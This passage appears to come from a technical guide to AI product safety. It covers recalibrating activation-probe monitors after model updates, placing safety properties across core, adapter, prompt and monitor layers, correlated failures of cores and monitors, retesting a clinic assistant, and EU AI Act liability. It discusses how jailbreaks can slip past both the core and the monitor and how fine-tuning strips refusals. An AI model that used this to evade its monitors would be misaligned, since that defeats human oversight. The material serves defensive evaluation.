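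An update can also spread the scores out. If the mean stayed at 0 but the standard deviation grew to 1.3, the threshold would be 2.33/1.3 = 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, and the false-positive rate would be 3.7%. To check whether these two changes explain the real results, Shire and Kim adjusted each old score to match the new mean and spread:

adjusted score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

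where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation for harmless prompts before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same figures afterwards. They then counted how many adjusted scores reached the old threshold. The predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90.5% of 63 cases. Most of those cases had not changed much, which makes prediction easier, but the figure was still 77.3% for the 22 in which the rate had moved.

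An operator can use the same reasoning to test a new core quickly, without new labels. The operator runs the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold through the new core, then estimates the new false-positive rate from the mean and spread of their scores. Shire and Kim's version raises a warning if the estimated rate has at least doubled or fallen by at least half. In their first group of tests, across many layers of each model, it detected 91.8% of the damaging updates and cleared 89.8% of the others. A rule based on large falls in AUC detected only 1.9% of the damaging updates.

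### Resetting the threshold on trusted harmless prompts

The operator can repair this by running the stored harmless prompts through the new core, sorting the new scores, and setting the threshold so that 1% of the prompts reach it. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. In the bell-curve example, the new threshold would be 2.33 + 1.3 = 3.63.

Shire and Kim found that this brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine tests of the first group. The average rate was 0.96 to 1.02 times the target, or 9,600 to 10,200 false alarms per million harmless prompts. The probe's weights stay the same, and the repair takes one pass through the stored prompts.

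Resetting the threshold also changes how many harmful prompts the probe catches. After the Mistral update in the first row, the probe would lose most of its additional catches along with the false alarms. After the update in the last row, resetting would lower the threshold, which should restore much of the lost detection. The operator can't confirm this with the harmless prompts alone and also needs a stored set of prompts already labelled as harmful.

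Someone has to check that the stored prompts are harmless. The threshold depends on the ten highest scores out of 1,000, and ten harmful prompts left in the set by mistake could have all ten of those scores. The new threshold would then be higher than the score of every harmless prompt, and the probe would let most harmful requests through.

The prompts should also resemble those the system receives. Shire and Kim cite a study in which resetting the threshold restored the intended rate only when the prompts came from the same population as those used to validate the original threshold. Public English test prompts would be a poor choice for a clinic whose patients write in Portuguese about their medicines.

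A larger set of prompts gives a more reliable threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the true false-positive rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 5,000, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. With only 100, a single unusual prompt would determine the threshold.

Resetting the threshold can't repair a probe that no longer reliably scores harmful prompts above harmless ones. The reset could hold the false-positive rate at 1%, but the probe would catch fewer harmful prompts. In Duan's benchmark, the share of harmful requests that probes caught at that rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points across all the updates.

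An operator who realigns the probe still needs to reset its threshold. When Shire and Kim mapped the new activations back to the old ones, AUC held up, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold often missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5. In the first group of tests, this happened in all nine cases with one mapping method and in six of nine with another. After an update, the operator should therefore first check the ranking on labelled prompts, realign or retrain the probe if the ranking has got worse, and then reset the threshold using the repaired probe's scores.

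## Assigning properties to layers, with a worked example

System prompts and monitors sit outside the core model, so an operator can change them without retraining it. An old principle from computer networking favours such outer layers, but it fails when someone can download the core model without them.

### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that some functions of a computer network can be fully implemented only in the application at the ends of the network, because only the application has the necessary information. A lower layer can at most make such a function more efficient.

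"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. A disk fault, a software bug, a memory error or the network can damage the file on the way, and a perfectly reliable network would prevent only the network damage. The file transfer program therefore has to read the copy back from the disk, calculate a checksum (a short number that almost always changes if the file does), compare it with the original's and try again if they differ. Once the program does that, a better network only reduces the number of retries.

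A network at MIT checked every packet on each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed their files were safe. But one gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data internally, where no check applied. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and the owners had to correct them by hand from old listings. Testing an adapter and a core separately leaves the same kind of gap between checks.

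In an AI product, the core corresponds to the network, and the clinic's complete assistant corresponds to the application. Saltzer and colleagues give two reasons why a function can be less efficient in a low layer. It burdens applications that don't need it, and the low layer may have less information than the layers above. Both reasons apply to a core trained never to diagnose. A hospital using that core would lose a function it wants, and the core lacks the information to distinguish a doctor from a patient. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for defences outside the model also rests on the model's lack of information.

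The analogy is imperfect because a checksum catches practically every damaged file, while a monitor misses some harmful answers. An unreliable network therefore only delays file transfers, but a less safe core lets more harmful answers reach users.

Open weights are a bigger problem for the argument. A file transfer program has no reason to skip its own check, but someone who downloads a core to get help with a poison will run it without a prompt or monitor. Saltzer and colleagues allowed for a similar case. They thought applications should encrypt their own messages, but a designer might also make the network encrypt everything in case a misbehaving user or program tried to send out secrets. They called their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule.

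An outer layer therefore suits a property that the operator wants to keep. A property that must hold even if the operator tries to remove it has to be in the core. Preferably, the core should lack the relevant knowledge rather than refuse to use it, because restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing a refusal.

### A placement procedure

The following procedure puts each property where the party who must guarantee it keeps control.

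1. List the properties, and name the party who must guarantee each one.
2. For each layer, note who can change it and how often.
3. Place each property in a layer that its guarantor controls and that the people it is meant to stop cannot remove.
4. Add a second layer if one failure could seriously harm someone before anybody noticed.
5. Decide which tests to rerun after each kind of change, before making any changes.

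The clinic's list has one property of each kind. The clinic's assistant should lack the knowledge to engineer a virus, refuse to help poison someone, rate the harmfulness of incoming messages from 0 to 3, follow the rule against diagnosis, and give exact lethal doses only to the clinic's pharmacists.

The core's developer has to guarantee the first two to the public, because nobody else can act before the weights are released. The clinic has to guarantee all five to its own patients.

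The next step is to record who controls the layers. The frequencies here are invented.

| Layer | Who can change it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Its developer releases versions; the clinic chooses one and can modify it | Twice a year |
| Medical adapter | The software vendor | Every three months |
| Language adapter | Its author, in a public repository | At any time |
| System prompt | The clinic | Every week |
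| Monitor | The host | At any time, perhaps without notice |

The clinic can keep its own copies of the core and adapters, so a new release changes nothing until the clinic installs it. It has no such control over the rented monitor. It should ask the host to announce updates, and run a small fixed set of prompts through the monitor every week in case the host forgets.

### The assignment table

Each cell below gives a layer's role and the reason for it.

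| Property | Core | Adapter | System prompt | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks virus-engineering knowledge | Main: protects even when someone runs the core alone | None: adding weights rarely deletes knowledge | None: text can't remove knowledge | Second: can block an answer if a search supplies the knowledge |
| Refuses to help poison someone | Main: remains when the outer layers are missing | Reserve: a safety adapter can restore lost refusals | Reinforcement: an extra sentence costs little | Second: has its own weights, which a merge doesn't change |
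| Grades messages | None: merging can destroy this skill | None: would compete with the other adapters | None: describing the scale doesn't supply the skill | Main: a separate text classifier needs no other layer |
| Doesn't diagnose | Support: supplies the skill of following rules | None: each new rule would need more training | Main: the clinic owns the rule and can edit it | Second: can catch a diagnosis if a patient talks the core out of the rule |
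| Gives lethal doses only to pharmacists | None: can't verify who is typing | None: loading the wrong one would lift the restriction | Second: tells the core which role the login system verified | Main: can apply a stricter setting to patients |

The grader should be a small classifier that the clinic runs itself and uses only for grading. Running another model costs more, but it avoids the loss of grading that Choudhary and colleagues saw after merging.

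The last row depends on the login system, which isn't one of the four layers. The login system adds the verified role to the prompt and selects the monitor's setting. If a credential check fails or times out, it should treat the user as a patient.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for several layers because no single safety technique guarantees enough safety by itself. But a second layer also blocks some harmless requests. If the core refuses 5% of harmless questions and the monitor blocks 4% of the rest, patients get no answer to 5% + 0.95 × 4% = 8.8% of their harmless questions. The clinic therefore uses only one layer for minor rules, such as answering in Portuguese. It also doesn't buy a second grader, since staff can instead read a weekly random sample of the messages graded 0.

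### The arithmetic of two layers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule for layered defences: multiply the layers' miss rates, provided that the layers fail independently. For a core and a monitor, the calculation that holds in every case is

share that gets through = (share of harmful requests the core complies with) × (share of those that the monitor misses)

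The clinic can get the second factor wrong by measuring the monitor's miss rate on all harmful requests instead of only those the core complies with. Suppose, with invented figures, that the core complies with 10% of harmful requests and the monitor misses 5% of all harmful requests. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 0.5% getting through. But a disguise that gets a request past the core may also get it past the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the requests the core complies with, 5% get through, ten times the estimate.

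Now suppose a merge raises the core's figure to 40% and the monitor's two rates stay the same.

| Core complies with | Monitor misses 5% of those | Monitor misses half of those |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (before the merge) | 0.5% | 5% |
| 40% (after the merge) | 2% | 20% |

Four times as many harmful answers reach users in both columns, even though the monitor hasn't changed. The 20% is pessimistic, because many of the requests that get past only the merged core are probably plain ones that the original core recognised, and the monitor should catch more than half of those.

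However, the 5% before the merge is plausible. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with seven defences against jailbreaks on one open-weight model. In all fifteen pairs that the researchers could measure, the defences tended to fail on the same requests. The correlation φ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for defences that always fail together, ranged from 0.30 to 0.75.

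These correlations can be applied to the clinic's invented figures. Let a be the share of all harmful requests that fool the core, and b the share that fool the monitor. Then

share that fools both = ab + φ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

With a = 10% and b = 5%, a φ of 0.30 gives a joint failure rate of about 2.5%, five times the 0.5% expected if the failures were independent. At a φ of 0.69, the rate is 5%, so every harmful request the monitor misses also gets past the core. A monitor that a vendor truthfully advertises as missing only 5% of harmful requests could therefore add much less protection than the clinic expects.

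Much of the correlation in that experiment disappeared when the researchers grouped requests by difficulty, so some requests may be hard for every defence. The clinic's patients would get the same harmful answers whatever causes the correlation.

Choosing a monitor unlike the core may help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of twelve models on 224 programming problems, in which programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would by chance. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. Diversity still helped, so the clinic has some reason to avoid a monitor from the same model family as its core.

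To measure the second factor, the clinic should collect the requests that its core complies with and count how many the monitor misses. This takes many prompts. If the core complies with 40 of 400 requests and the monitor misses 2 of those 40, the measured miss rate is 5%, but the Wilson interval runs from about 1% to 17%. The clinic should also test the complete assistant, which counts the harmful answers that get past both layers, however their failures overlap.

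### Which tests to rerun

The clinic can now fix its retesting rules.

| Change | Tests to rerun | Tests to skip |
|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | Operator's rules, over-refusal, user restriction | Missing knowledge, grading |
| New, replaced or merged adapter | Refusals, over-refusal, operator's rules, user restriction, medical exam questions, and a short test of missing knowledge | Grading |
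| New core | Everything except grading | Grading |
| Updated monitor | Harmful answers caught, harmless requests blocked, user restriction | Tests of the core alone |
| Updated grader | Grading | Everything else |

Every change except a new grader also calls for a test of the complete assistant. The grader is exempt because it reads messages separately and does not affect the answers.

### Merging a new language adapter into the core

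Suppose the Brazilian Portuguese adapter's author publishes a better version. The clinic wants to merge it into the core's weights to make the assistant slightly faster. Before merging, the clinic saves the unmerged core and the adapter's two matrices, A and B.

The clinic tests refusal first. It attaches the medical adapter to the merged core, because patients will use that combination, and sends 400 harmful requests in Portuguese and English. Some use drug names from the medical adapter's training data. The clinic then sends harmless questions about doses to measure over-refusal, and medical exam questions to check that the model still works.

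To test whether the merged core still follows the prompt, the clinic asks for a diagnosis with and without the prompt in place, sometimes late in a long conversation. It also checks that the core uses the login system's record of a user's role rather than a patient's claim to be a pharmacist.

A short test is enough to check that the dangerous biology knowledge is still missing. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models didn't regain it from fine-tuning on Wikipedia, and ordinary Portuguese text is unlikely to restore it either. But the clinic should still run the test, because the adapter comes from a stranger.

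The clinic can leave the grader and the login system alone. If the host's monitor reads only text, its scores on a stored set of messages won't change, so there is no need to repeat that test, but the clinic does need to run the merged core's new harmful answers through the monitor. If the monitor is an activation probe, the host has to check its ranking on labelled prompts and then reset its threshold.

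Suppose the attack success rate (ASR) on the 400 requests rises from 4% to 14%. Comparing the responses one by one, the clinic finds that 46 changed from refusals to harmful answers and 6 changed the other way. The true rise is probably between 7 and 13 points, which is above the clinic's tolerance of 5. The clinic should not release this version while relying on the monitor to catch the additional harmful answers.

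Because it kept the original files, it can go back to the unmerged core and try adding a smaller share of the adapter, or use a safety adapter to restore the refusals. Either choice creates a new combination, which needs the same tests again.

### Installing a new core version

Six months later, the core's developer updates it. The new version affects nearly every row of the assignment table, so the order of the tests matters.

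The clinic tests the new core alone before paying anyone to train adapters for it. It asks the developer whether the new version had the same pretraining filter and checks the answer by asking the core about virus engineering. Then it measures refusals, over-refusal and obedience to the prompt. If the core already does worse than the clinic will tolerate, the clinic can stop there and keep the old version.

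If the core passes, the clinic needs new medical and language adapters and must replace any stored safety adapter or safety vector. Once it has the new adapters, it repeats all the tests it ran after the language merge, this time with a full test of missing knowledge.

The system prompt may also need rewording, as McCauley and colleagues' results suggest. The clinic should compare two or three versions of its no-diagnosis rule on the new core, since the version that worked best before may no longer do so.

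A text monitor can stay as it is, but the clinic must remeasure how many of the new core's harmful answers it misses. If the monitor is a probe, the host may have to realign or retrain it and must then reset its threshold. The clinic should keep the old core until that work is finished.

The grader and the login system again need no retesting. Keeping those two functions out of the core saves the clinic some work with every later release.

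### Who is legally responsible for a modified model

The clinic's tests don't determine who is legally responsible for the modified model. Suppose the clinic offers its assistant at a new branch in Lisbon. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the core's developer, from the provider of a system built on it, which could be the clinic. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model.

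The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill that gap. The European Commission treats a downstream modifier as the new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

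A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. This is one-third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a model with systemic risk (roughly, one of the most advanced), and one-third of 10²³ otherwise.

The clinic falls far below the threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of training data. If the core was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier training the whole model would need more than 5 trillion to exceed the threshold. An adapter trained on 100 million tokens would use about 1/150,000 of the original compute, and the merge involves no training. The core's developer therefore remains the model's provider.

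The compute criterion is a poor guide to changes in safety. Bhardwaj and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with 100 harmful examples, which took negligible compute. The European Commission could still decide that such a change significantly raised systemic risk, since the criterion is only indicative. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed the one-third threshold.

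The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that neither the Act nor the guidelines assign responsibility for a modification below the threshold. By implication, responsibility stays with the original provider, even though that company didn't make the change and may not know about it. Orrick warns that the model's documentation could go out of date because nobody has to update it.

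Even a modifier who crosses the threshold usually has to document only the modification and its new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, who counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights.

If the clinic uses an open-weight model, it may have no legal right to the information it needs for its first test of a new core. Providers normally have to inform companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations, but those that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

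The clinic is more likely to acquire duties as the provider of a system. According to the law firm Freshfields, someone who makes a general-purpose system high-risk by modifying it becomes the provider of the new system. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the full high-risk rules cover AI safety components in medical devices, but a July 2026 amendment postponed those rules to August 2, 2028. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the classification depends on the purpose described in the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents. If the clinic promotes the assistant for general medical use and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the assistant's purpose will include them. The clinic should therefore state the limit on diagnosis in those documents as well as in the system prompt.

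High-risk systems in use before the new date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the core could be such a change, so the clinic should get legal advice first.

The guidelines on modified models show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On August 24, the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2,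 2027 to comply, so an older core may still lack the required documentation.
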